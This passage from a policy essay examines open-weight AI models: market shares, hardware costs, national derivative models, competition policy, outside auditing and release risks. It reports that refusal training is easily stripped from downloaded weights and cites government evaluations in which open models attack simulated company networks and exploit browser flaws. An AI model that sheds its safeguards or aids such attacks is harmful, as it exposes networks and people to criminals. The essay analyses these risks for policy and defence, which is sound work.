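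Leaders haven't lasted long so far, though. Mistral's models were the base of 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, but all of Europe's share was down to 4% by February 2026. Meta had 37.4% of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025, but no model in the top ten by August. DeepSeek fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% the following January, while the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi rose from zero to 27.2% with a model it had released in December.

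凤凰网科技 reports that seven of the ten biggest open-weight developers on OpenRouter are in China and that those seven account for 83% of open-weight tokens. According to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, one DeepSeek model processed 77.8 trillion tokens in a week in early December 2026, six times as many as the runner-up, another DeepSeek model.

Open weights have broken the early dominance of three American companies and given buyers more developers to choose from. On OpenRouter, the number of open-weight developers reached 75 by December 2025, while the number of closed ones had stayed at 10 since April. But DeepSeek and Alibaba are both based in Hangzhou, so a European government worried about depending on American companies may now worry about depending on Chinese ones.

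### What downloads and token counts miss

Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. A bank may download a model once, copy it to its own servers and use it for millions of customers. Programmers often set up automatic tests that fetch a small model every time they change their code, so one team can generate thousands of downloads without using the model for anything. Small models therefore dominate the totals. In February 2026, six small Qwen 3 models had about as many downloads as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

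Tokens measure actual use, but they aren't all worth the same. An agent that rereads the same file a hundred times uses far more tokens than a lawyer who asks one valuable question. A few heavy users can also skew the figures. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that in June only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production, although such models accounted for 29% of the tokens.

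The marketplaces also cover a small and unusual part of the market. Their customers are mostly software developers, and their figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. Vercel's open-weight figures count only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, so they leave out Qwen. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, reports that the host Fireworks announced more than 40 trillion tokens a day for its customers' customised models alone. OpenRouter's total for all models was about 36 trillion a day (250 trillion a week). Amazon and Microsoft are probably large hosts too, but Lambert has never seen either say how much of its business comes from open-weight models. Lambert calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise".

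These figures don't measure profit, which the argument about market power mainly concerns. If a host charges a customer a dollar and pays a cloud company 80 cents of it to use Nvidia chips, the marketplace still records a dollar of spending on an open-weight model.

### Cloud companies and chipmakers

Share prices might show whether investors expect open weights to hurt large technology companies. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examined 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. It compared how financial market prices moved from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after with their usual trend.

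In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta did worse around releases of open-weight models than around releases of closed ones, which is consistent with open weights spreading the gains more widely. But many of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance, and for Google and Amazon the pattern reversed slightly once releases from 2025 were included. Björkegren concludes that the data can't be used to answer the question.

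Government bonds gave a clearer result. The interest rate on 30-year US bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. One possible explanation is that open models lead many ordinary companies to borrow and invest in AI, while the companies behind closed models can pay from their own funds. Björkegren lists others, including that investors expect faster growth or greater danger from open models. Investors seem to see a difference between open and closed models, but the result doesn't show who they think will benefit.

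*AI Premium*, a working paper from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that companies whose share prices tended to rise when AI use grew went on to earn higher returns. This held for growth in the use of closed models and in use by paying customers, but not for growth in open-weight use. The finding is at least consistent with the spending figures, in which the money goes to closed models.

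There is little financial evidence, so much of the answer depends on how the industry works. When hosts compete by cutting prices, customers use more and the hosts need more chips, which benefits Nvidia. The effect on cloud companies is more mixed. They rent computers to smaller hosts but also compete with them, and it is harder for them to overcharge customers who can move an open-weight model to a cheaper cloud.

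Widder and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point. Publishing weights doesn't give anyone the means to manufacture chips. It would weaken Nvidia only if it helped rival chips gain users, for instance by letting a host adapt a model to run on them without asking its developer. The specialised hosts Groq and Cerebras already run open-weight models on chips they designed themselves and compete on speed, but they are small compared with Nvidia.

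### What it takes to run Kimi K3

A company that wants to avoid hosts and cloud companies can buy its own chips. The cost depends first on how much memory the model needs, because a model runs quickly only if all its weights fit in the chips' memory at once.

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 2,800 gigabytes at 8 bits (one byte) each. Holding them would take 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. At 4 bits each, the weights would fill 1,400 gigabytes and need 10 chips.

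The model Moonshot published is 1.56 terabytes and needs 12 chips. Its size works out to about 4.5 bits per weight, so most of the weights must be in a 4-bit format, with some parts stored more precisely.

Twelve chips would leave little memory for the text the model is working on, and a busy service handles many long requests at once. Manufacturers usually sell these chips in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum is two servers with 16 chips. In early 2025 the older and smaller H100 cost about $25,000. Even at that price, 16 chips would cost $400,000, not including the servers, the fast network between them, the electricity or the engineers.

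A large bank can easily afford this, but it may still be poor value. If the bank's staff use the chips only 5% of the time, the hardware cost per answer is twenty times what it would be with constant use. A host avoids this problem by sharing its chips among many customers. Economies of scale therefore push most K3 users towards a host, even those who could buy the equipment.

Small open-weight models give their users the independence that supporters of open weights describe. Longpre and colleagues found that the average model people downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion weights, but the median had only 406 million. At 16 bits per weight, that median model takes up less than a gigabyte and runs on an ordinary laptop, so its user needs no host, cloud company or special chip. Users of a model 7,000 times larger are much less independent.

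K3 users who rely on a host can at least bargain by threatening to switch to another. A university or small country that wants more independence would need access to chips on terms it can influence, for example through publicly owned computers.

### A permanent copy and an unpromised next version

Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it, but they have no guarantee of getting the next version. This matters because models go out of date quickly. In July 2026, 81% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway went to models that weren't on it six months earlier. A company stuck with its January model would still have that model, but its competitors would have moved on to better ones.

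The terms can also change between versions. A large host that built its business on Moonshot's K2 can keep selling it freely, but needs Moonshot's agreement to sell K3.

Governments and national laboratories have the same problem when they build on someone else's weights. A typical project takes a foreign open-weight model, trains it further on a lot of text in the national language, and then fine-tunes it to answer questions. This costs a small fraction of training from scratch, and for a language such as Greek it may be the only affordable way to get a good model.

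The Athena Research Center in Greece built its Meltemi model on Mistral 7B in 2024, and its successor, Llama-Krikri, on Meta's Llama 3.1. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, has built versions of its SEA-LION model for Southeast Asian languages on Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it released one built on Qwen. The Indian start-up Sarvam built Sarvam-M on Mistral Small and released it in May 2025, shortly after the government chose the company to develop a national model.

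These projects own their derivative models in a meaningful sense, since no foreign company or government can switch off the copies of Llama-Krikri in Athens. But each project inherited choices it had no part in, such as the contents of the original training data, and depended on a foreign company to publish a better model.

A project that builds on one developer's open-weight models depends on that developer to release new ones. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 but didn't release its next major open-weight language model, Muse Glimmer, until August 2026. A laboratory committed to Meta's models would have had to use an ageing one for those sixteen months or start again with another developer's. Projects that build on Qwen run the same risk with Alibaba, and the limits that Beijing was reportedly considering in July could also affect them.

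Switching to a different base model is tedious but possible. A laboratory can't copy the changes it made to one model's weights into a model with a different architecture, so it has to repeat the training. It can reuse its collection of text, its tests and what its staff have learned. Athena and AI Singapore both changed suppliers this way. Sarvam went further and in 2026 released models that it had trained from scratch, so building on a foreign model can also be a first step towards doing without one.

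This suggests that independence depends less on holding any particular set of weights than on having several developers who publish good ones. When Meta stopped publishing weights, people could turn to Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek or Google. If most national projects settled on Alibaba's Qwen, as most people who upload derivative models already have, and Alibaba then stopped publishing, those projects would have fewer and weaker alternatives.

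### What competition authorities have said

In June 2023, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of America's two competition agencies, warned that companies might be "open first, closed later". A company might give its technology away to attract users and data, then close it once customers depended on it and rivals had fallen behind.

A year later the FTC's staff were more positive. In their July 2024 statement, *On Open-Weights Foundation Models*, they wrote that such models could drive innovation, reduce costs and increase consumer choice, as open-source software had done. The statement was never binding policy, and the FTC removed it from its website later in 2025, after the agency's leadership changed that January.

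Britain's Competition and Markets Authority took a similar position in 2023, when it included a lasting mixture of open and closed models among its principles for a healthy market. In April 2024 it focused more on the companies behind the models. It had found more than 90 partnerships and investments linking AI developers with the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It worried that companies controlling chips, data or computing power could restrict others' access to them. In July 2024 the British, American and European authorities jointly listed control over such inputs as one of the main risks to competition in AI. Widder and colleagues raise similar concerns, and publishing weights does little to address them.

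In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Meta was unfairly keeping rival AI companies off WhatsApp. By then, Meta had published more widely used weights than any other American company. If the allegation is right, a start-up could download Llama for free but still be unable to distribute its assistant through WhatsApp.

In 2023, the FTC's staff feared that companies would attract customers with open models and then lock them in by restricting access. This has partly happened. Meta moved from open to closed models, though it has since partly reopened, and Moonshot has tightened its terms. Neither seems to have locked in many customers, because other developers offered models that were at least as good. If Alibaba restricted access to Qwen while many derivative models still relied on it, the effect would be more serious. Competition law would probably do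 little to help, since even a dominant company doesn't normally have to give away its next product.

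## Can the public oversee a model better when its weights are open?

Open weights let outsiders examine a model far more thoroughly. But they reveal little about how the developer made the model, and nobody can keep track of how people use all the copies. A journalist can use the weights to find out whether a model avoids criticising its home government, but mostly can't find out whose books went into the training data or how many fraudsters use the model. Even clear findings lead to change only if somebody has the power to act on them.

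### Testing an unchanged model

If a researcher reports in March that a closed model gives dangerous medical advice and the company replaces the model in April, nobody else can check the March result. If the model's weights are open, critics can keep a downloaded copy and repeat the test years later, and so can the developer if it considers the test unfair.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) independently tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, running it on cloud chips with the settings DeepSeek recommended. It first repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests, a set of hard science questions, and got the same result, which suggested that it had set the model up properly. It then ran tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. On DeepSeek's chosen tests, V4 Pro looked about as good as two-month-old American models, but on CAISI's it was about level with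 GPT-5, which was eight months old. It scored 46% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 63% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 79% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

If CAISI had used DeepSeek's paid service instead, it would have had to send its unpublished test questions to DeepSeek's computers, and it couldn't have been sure which version of the model was answering.

CAISI is not a neutral examiner. According to its 2025 report on DeepSeek, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. However, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and anyone who doubts its scores on the public tests can download V4 Pro and repeat them. Outsiders can't repeat the unpublished tests, where much of the gap appeared.

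### Looking inside a model

When a closed model refuses a question, outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer trained it to refuse or put a separate filter in front of it. With open weights, outsiders can run the model without the filter and see whether it still refuses. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses DeepSeek's R1 as an example. R1's refusals and party-line answers on Chinese politics come partly from the weights, and independent groups have altered those weights so that the model answers, with little loss of ability elsewhere.

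Researchers can also test whether a model's account of itself is reliable, which matters because some oversight methods involve reading the model's stated reasoning or asking it to criticise its own work. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered parts of the computation inside eight open-weight models while they ran, then asked each model whether anyone had done so. For comparison, the experiment included sham runs with no alteration and an observer that saw only the model's visible text. None of the models answered better than chance.

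The experiment could not have been done through a chat window, because it requires changing numbers partway through the model's calculation. The result applies only to the models tested, and Ferrara leaves open whether future ones will do better. For closed models, only the developer, or someone the developer gives access, can run the same experiment.

### Measuring what a model has memorised

Authors who sue AI companies often claim that a model contains copies of their books. The companies tend to reply that it contains only statistical patterns. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested both claims on 14 models and 200 books.

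They took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the 50 individual tokens, so it is usually tiny. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would reproduce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). The researchers counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%. They then moved ten characters further into the book and repeated the test.

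As a check, the researchers tested the method on books published in 2025, after Meta finished training Llama 3.1. Apart from copyright notices and famous quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

Most of the models had memorised little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely. Passages that it would reproduce at least 1% of the time covered 91% of the first Harry Potter book. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, the figure was 0.4%. When the researchers gave the model the opening words of the Harry Potter book, it produced a near-perfect copy of the whole book. The model had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from the full collection of books, so nobody could have told from an average that it had memorised some books almost completely.

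Researchers can also scrutinize closed models this way. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes how researchers extracted four whole books, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it is much harder to measure how much of a given book a closed model has memorized. With the weights, Cooper and colleagues could calculate each passage's probability in a single pass. A researcher who sees only the model's answers would need about a thousand requests to detect a passage that the model produces one time in a thousand. *The Great Gatsby* contains roughly 27,000 overlapping passages, so testing the whole book this way would take about 27 million requests, and the company could suspend the account at any point.

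### The limits of examining weights

Many people who are free to examine a large model can't afford to. According to Solaiman and colleagues, fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, which works out at 41 H100 chips. The book experiments would have taken 394 days on a single chip. A university can rent that much computing power, but a newspaper or a patients' group probably won't.

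The downloaded weights may also differ from what the public uses. A developer's app can use extra filters, hidden instructions or a newer version of the model. If an auditor finds that the downloaded R1 model answers a question, DeepSeek's app still may not. The auditor's conclusions may not hold for derivative models either, because further training can add faults or remove them.

Even a good test can miss a problem if it is run in the wrong language. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. With open weights, a speaker of any other language can run the same test without waiting for an official body to do it.

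### What weights leave out about how a model was made

The final weights blend the effects of trillions of tokens, and nobody can reverse the training to recover the text. The weights also contain no record of what the developer paid its data labellers, how much electricity it used, or which safety tests an earlier version failed.

Memorised text is a partial exception. Cooper and colleagues found such high probabilities for passages from certain books that they concluded that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google had very likely trained models on at least parts of them, although none of the three had disclosed it. But *Sandman Slim* was in Llama's training data and left almost no trace in the weights, so an author who finds no trace of a book can't conclude that the developer left it out.

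For everything else, the public depends on what the developer chooses to publish or is legally required to publish. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, points out that if the documentation is poor, those who adopt the model have to assess the risks themselves.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, measures how much companies disclose. It has 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model, and every yes earns a point. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), has 34 questions about how the model was made, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use and effects. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could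 then dispute their scores.

A company earns a point for disclosing something, whether or not it behaved well. A developer that disclosed that it paid its data workers badly would score higher than one that paid them well but did not disclose it.

In the 2024 edition, the average score rose from 37 to 58, largely because companies gave the researchers information they hadn't published before. Developers of open models scored somewhat higher than developers of closed ones, most clearly on disclosing the data, labour and computing that went into a model.

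The average fell to 41 in the 2025 edition, probably partly because the researchers made the questions harder, replacing more than half of them and tightening others. Companies also cooperated less. Seven of the 23 the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 14 of 19 the year before.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), open developers still scored higher than closed ones, averaging about 50 points against 35. Most of that lead comes from IBM, whose 95 points are the highest score in the index's history. Without IBM, the open average drops to 39. DeepSeek scored 32 points and Alibaba 26. Together with Meta, they average 30, which is below the closed average.

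The table shows the share of available points that six companies earned on selected topics.

| Topic | DeepSeek (open) | Alibaba (open) | Meta (open) | IBM (open) | Anthropic (closed) | OpenAI (closed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic facts about the model | 75% | 75% | 75% | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Contents of the training data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Computing and energy | 44% | 11% | 22% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
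| Risks and risk tests | 20% | 0% | 20% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Usage | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 0% | 29% | 100% | 57% | 71% |

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta scored well on basic facts about the model, which developers have to publish anyway for others to run the weights. They scored 20% for training data because they disclosed only its size. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how they built their models but considerably more about risks and monitoring. A member of the public would not learn enough from either group.

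IBM put the cost of its small Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, of which the final pre-training run accounted for only $2 million. The rest went on preparing data, trying out settings and later training. Outsiders normally lack such figures, and an estimate based on the number of weights and the amount of training text would have missed four-fifths of the cost. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the main figures on environmental effects. Meta, one of the exceptions, reported 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions from training Llama 4.

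Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. They also note that the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which want to know what they are buying. Writer scored 72 with a closed model. Customer pressure therefore seems to increase transparency more than publishing weights does.

A newer audit, *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), suggests that disclosure about training hasn't improved since. It applied 24 of the index's questions about pre-training to 41 releases, with a cut-off in late August 2026. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.2 points out of 24. None came with training code, a breakdown of the subjects in the data, or enough detail for someone else to assemble the same data. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 for its early models to 3 for the latest one in the audit. Meta's first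 Llama paper named its data sources and the share of each, but Meta's later reports gave only broader categories.

### What researchers can learn from published data

The other 14 releases in Islam and Zaman's audit came with data and code, or enough information to reproduce them. They averaged 16.1 points, and the lowest of them scored higher than the best open-weight release. The comparison is partly circular, as Islam and Zaman acknowledge, because publishing data and code both put a model in this group and earned it points.

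Better evidence for publishing data comes from what people have found in it. In 2021, researchers examined C4, a public collection of web text that Google had used to train its T5 model. They found that filters meant to remove unsuitable pages had removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minority groups, and that C4 contained questions from tests that developers use to grade models.

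An auditor with only T5's weights might have noticed that the model wrote poorly about some groups, but could not have established that a filter had deleted the relevant pages. The cause matters because a developer can correct a filter before training its next model. Publishing the data also makes up for gaps in the documentation. For example, none of the 14 fully open releases gave an adequate breakdown of languages, but anyone with the data can work one out.

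Few developers of open-weight models fully describe their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. It contrasts them with a Swiss public consortium that published a model's weights, data and training code.

### Watching how people use a model

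A closed developer can monitor requests and suspend accounts, but it decides how much of this to make public. Anthropic has published an analysis of a million conversations with Claude, which is more than most companies have done. Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed figures for how much people used its flagship model.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit of companies and civil-society groups, has studied how 13 developers report the effects of their models. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), its researchers reviewed more than 150 documents to see, among other things, whether developers shared information on usage and reported incidents. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. A regulator may then learn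 of a wave of AI-assisted fraud without the people at risk finding out.

No one holds a central record of how an open-weight model is used. Hosts still see the requests they handle, but an investigator would have to approach each host separately and would learn nothing about people who run their own copies.

Repositories such as Hugging Face count model downloads. CAISI used these figures to judge how widely people had adopted Kimi K2 Thinking. A month after release, it had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 at the same stage, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Download counts are useful for comparing the popularity of models, but they don't show how people used them.

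The public loses less than it might seem when a developer has no logs of how people use its model, because the public never saw closed developers' logs. The developer does lose the ability to notice abuse and stop it, which is valuable but isn't public oversight. The lack of logs also protects people with good reasons for privacy, such as a journalist's sources.

Some information on harm doesn't depend on logs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, recommends a system for reporting harmful events after a model's release, like those doctors use to report side effects of medicines. A hospital could report a dangerous error whether it used Claude or its own copy of Qwen. The system would work less well for derivative models, because the hospital may not know which company's weights its software supplier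 started from.

### Who can act on an audit?

People who favour open weights often present them as a form of accountability, because a company can't hide a fault that anyone can test for. But accountability also requires somebody to answer for the fault and face consequences if they don't fix it.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed well for generations, and identified eight principles that those communities tended to follow. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies these principles to AI. They include monitoring, penalties that grow with the offence, cheap ways of settling disputes, and rules that most of the affected people can help change. Publishing weights makes monitoring easier but doesn't provide the other three.

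Suppose an audit shows that a model ranks job applicants with foreign names lower than equally qualified ones. If the model is closed, the developer can correct it for every employer within days. It can also deny the problem, or quietly change the model so that the auditor can no longer demonstrate the fault. If the weights are open, the developer can't alter copies that others have already downloaded, so the auditor can still demonstrate it. An employer can fine-tune its own copy to reduce the bias without asking anyone, as independent groups did with R1's censorship, and share the repaired version. But another employer may never hear of the audit and keep using the faulty copy, and nobody has a way to find that employer or update its copy.

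So people can correct a published model, but only one copy at a time. This helps users who want to fix a fault and have the skill to do it, but it does little for the rejected applicants, who didn't choose the model and can't inspect the employer's copy. Their best remedy is probably to sue the employer for discrimination, and the audit would be useful evidence.

Copyright holders are in a similar position. Cooper and colleagues explain that American law would allow a court to order a model's destruction if it decided that the model contained an illegal copy of a book. Meta would have to obey such an order for its own copies of Llama 3.1 70B, but thousands of other people have the file. The threat of damages might still make Meta more careful with its next model, but it might also make Meta less willing to publish the weights, since the open weights let researchers measure the copying so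 precisely. So far Meta has won the lawsuit that authors brought over books including *Sandman Slim*.

### Structured access for auditors

Critics of open release reply that the public doesn't need copies of the weights, because a developer can give selected auditors much deeper access than its customers have. This is called structured access. An auditor working on the developer's computers might examine the model's internal calculations, test a version without safety training, or read the results of internal tests. Fraudsters would gain nothing from this, because the weights would stay with the developer. Done well, structured access would give the auditor more than open weights do, because it could also include the training data and the developer's records of use.

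The technical side looks manageable. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for studying data and models without obtaining copies of them.

The main weakness is that the developer still grants the access. It can choose a friendly auditor, allow two weeks for work that needs three months, rule out awkward questions, or require approval before the auditor publishes. An auditor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Outsiders often can't tell what access a developer has given. In the 2025 index, only five of the 13 companies named the outside parties they had hired to assess risks, and only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they gave anyone special access and roughly how many people had it.

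Structured access also limits who can verify an audit. If a single auditor declares a closed model safe, a sceptical scientist cannot repeat the work. Any laboratory with enough chips can repeat Ferrara's experiment or the book study, even if the developer finds its questions silly or hostile. This often benefits research, because nobody knows in advance which questions will matter.

A law could remove much of the developer's discretion by requiring it to give independent auditors access and let them publish their findings. The California report recommends a more modest step, legal protection for outside evaluators, so that a company can't punish good-faith researchers for testing its model. Without such rules, structured access depends on the goodwill of the company being examined.

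Developers can both publish a model's weights and allow outside audits. Moonshot has published K3's weights, and it could let independent researchers search the training data on Moonshot's computers without releasing text that it may have no right to share. The researchers could then check for copyrighted books and leaked test questions, which they can't reliably do from the weights alone.

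## Do the risks of release justify a check on the developer's choice?

The risks of release probably justify a check on the developer's choice for the most capable models. A check means somebody outside the developer examines a model before release and can delay the release, set conditions on it or stop it. Government testers have found that the best open-weight models reach each level of hacking skill only months after closed ones, and that one of them can sometimes take over a small, badly defended company network without human help. But there is still little proof that published weights have caused serious harm that would not have happened otherwise, and most open-weight models are too weak for a check to be worth considering.

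### The argument for a check

When a criminal gang uses published weights to shut down a hospital's computers, the developer suffers little of the harm. Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision that led to it. A developer that weighs only its own gains and losses will accept more risk than those people would.

The law often deals with externalities by making whoever caused the harm pay for it afterwards. That works poorly for published weights. Investigators may never learn which model a criminal group used, or whose weights a derivative model came from, and the damage could exceed the developer's assets.

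A downloaded copy of a model keeps only one of a closed model's protections, its trained refusals. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. The models hardly ever refused the institute's hacking tasks, and its testers got past the few refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro with little effort.

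Because a developer can neither recall nor repair published weights, an examination has to come before release if it is to prevent harm.

The argument has weaknesses. Externalities can also be positive: a clinic that uses a free model benefits without paying the developer, so a self-interested developer may publish too little as well as too much. Taken alone, the argument would also justify restricting free software for probing networks, which anyone may publish and which both attackers and defenders use. Few people would want a government to approve each such program. Whether a model is different depends on how much it adds to what criminals already have.

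### Measuring what a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step method for estimating marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to that already posed by closed models, existing open models and other tools. One of the paper's cases, fake sexual images of real people, illustrates the method well.

1. Describe the threat, including who would misuse the model and against whom. Here, somebody makes a sexual image of a classmate without consent.
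2. Establish the existing risk. Photo-editing software could already produce such images, but it took skill and time.
3. Establish the existing defences. Some laws forbid these images, and some platforms remove them.
4. Look for evidence of the added risk. Open image generators let people with no skill make such images in minutes, and people have done so.
5. Ask how easily society can defend itself against the addition. This is hard, because the image humiliates the victim even when everyone knows it is fake.
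6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as whether closed image services would have refused the same requests.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case. They thought the added risk from automated searches for software flaws was low at the time, because hackers already had other tools for finding them and defenders could use the models too.

They then applied the six steps to earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing emails to biological weapons, and found the research insufficient to say how much risk open models added. Some studies of biological weapons, for example, had shown that a model would give out information about a pathogen but had not tested whether a search engine would have supplied the same information. The paper mostly showed that nobody had measured the risks properly, though people sometimes cite it as if it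 had shown them to be small.

### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

The measurements have improved most for hacking. AISI tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what compiled code does. Eighteen suit a technically minded beginner, and eight would normally require someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

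AISI also put the models inside simulated company networks and told them to attack. One network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 computers. Completing the attack requires 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

AISI calculated the lag by finding the closed model with about the same score and counting the months between the two release dates. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. On the short tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months, and on The Last Ones it matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. CAISI, using its own tests, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6.

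AISI's range of four to seven months comes from a small sample. V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2 in the simulated networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. A model that stalls halfway may lack hacking skill or may just be bad at keeping track of a long job. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

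At the developers' advertised prices, a long run in the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though each would probably not get as far.

#### The evaluation of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, while Moonshot still offered it only as a service. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from The Last Ones and from ExploitBench, a public test with 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages inside Google's Chrome browser. A model taking ExploitBench has to turn a known flaw into an exploit, code that uses the flaw to attack a computer. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own commands.

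| Model | Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) | ExploitBench score | Flaws on which it ran its own commands (of 41) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 11 | 24% | Not given |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 17 | 32% | 0 |
| Strongest American closed models | 28.5 | Well above K3 | 20 on average |

On ExploitBench, K3 often got partway but never reached the last and most serious stage. In The Last Ones, it finished all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models finished in six or seven. A one-in-ten success rate would still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying, but repeated attempts are riskier on real networks because failures set off alarms. The Last Ones has neither alarms nor defenders. The institutes call their results preliminary.

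They tested the American models with the protective filters switched off, to measure their full ability. An ordinary criminal can't switch those filters off. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. Comparing raw ability therefore understates what K3 gives to someone whom Anthropic or OpenAI would block.

#### The choice of comparison

As with gpt-oss, K3's marginal risk depends on which model it is compared with. K3 gives a criminal far more help than a closed model whose safeguards hold, but in a simulated network it completes an average of six more steps than GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. If a new model passes the test by being no more than a little more dangerous than the last one published, a series of releases that each pass can take the public from harmless models to dangerous ones.

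A fixed limit on dangerous ability avoids this drift, but it can forbid a release that would make no difference because an equally strong model is already public. Regulators could use both approaches by setting a limit and then asking whether a model above it adds anything to what is already public. The first developer to cross the limit would still make the most important decision.

### Adding the lag to a date

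Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. That model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another closed model from the same month, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, one as capable as Mythos Preview should have appeared between 7 August and 7 November 2026.

The sum takes several things for granted:

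- The lag stays the same after an unusually large jump. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict this, since GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before the jump.
- Somebody publishes the weights. The lag reflects companies' release decisions as well as their skill, and it would grow if the leading Chinese developers kept their best models closed.
- The announcement is the right starting point. Anthropic had the model earlier, and outside defenders could use it only if Anthropic chose them.
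- Models with similar average scores are similarly dangerous. K3's record on ExploitBench shows how a respectable score can hide the lack of one crucial skill.

Z.ai published the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, on 25 August, according to *GLM-5.3*, a post by the Italian company noze. That was about four and a half months after the Mythos announcement. If GLM-5.3 counts as equal to Mythos Preview, the forecast was right and the lag was near the short end of the range.

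### GLM-5.3 and the reaction to it

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then held the weights back for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, and published them three days before its own deadline. Z.ai chose the testers, set the length of the test and decided what to do about the results.

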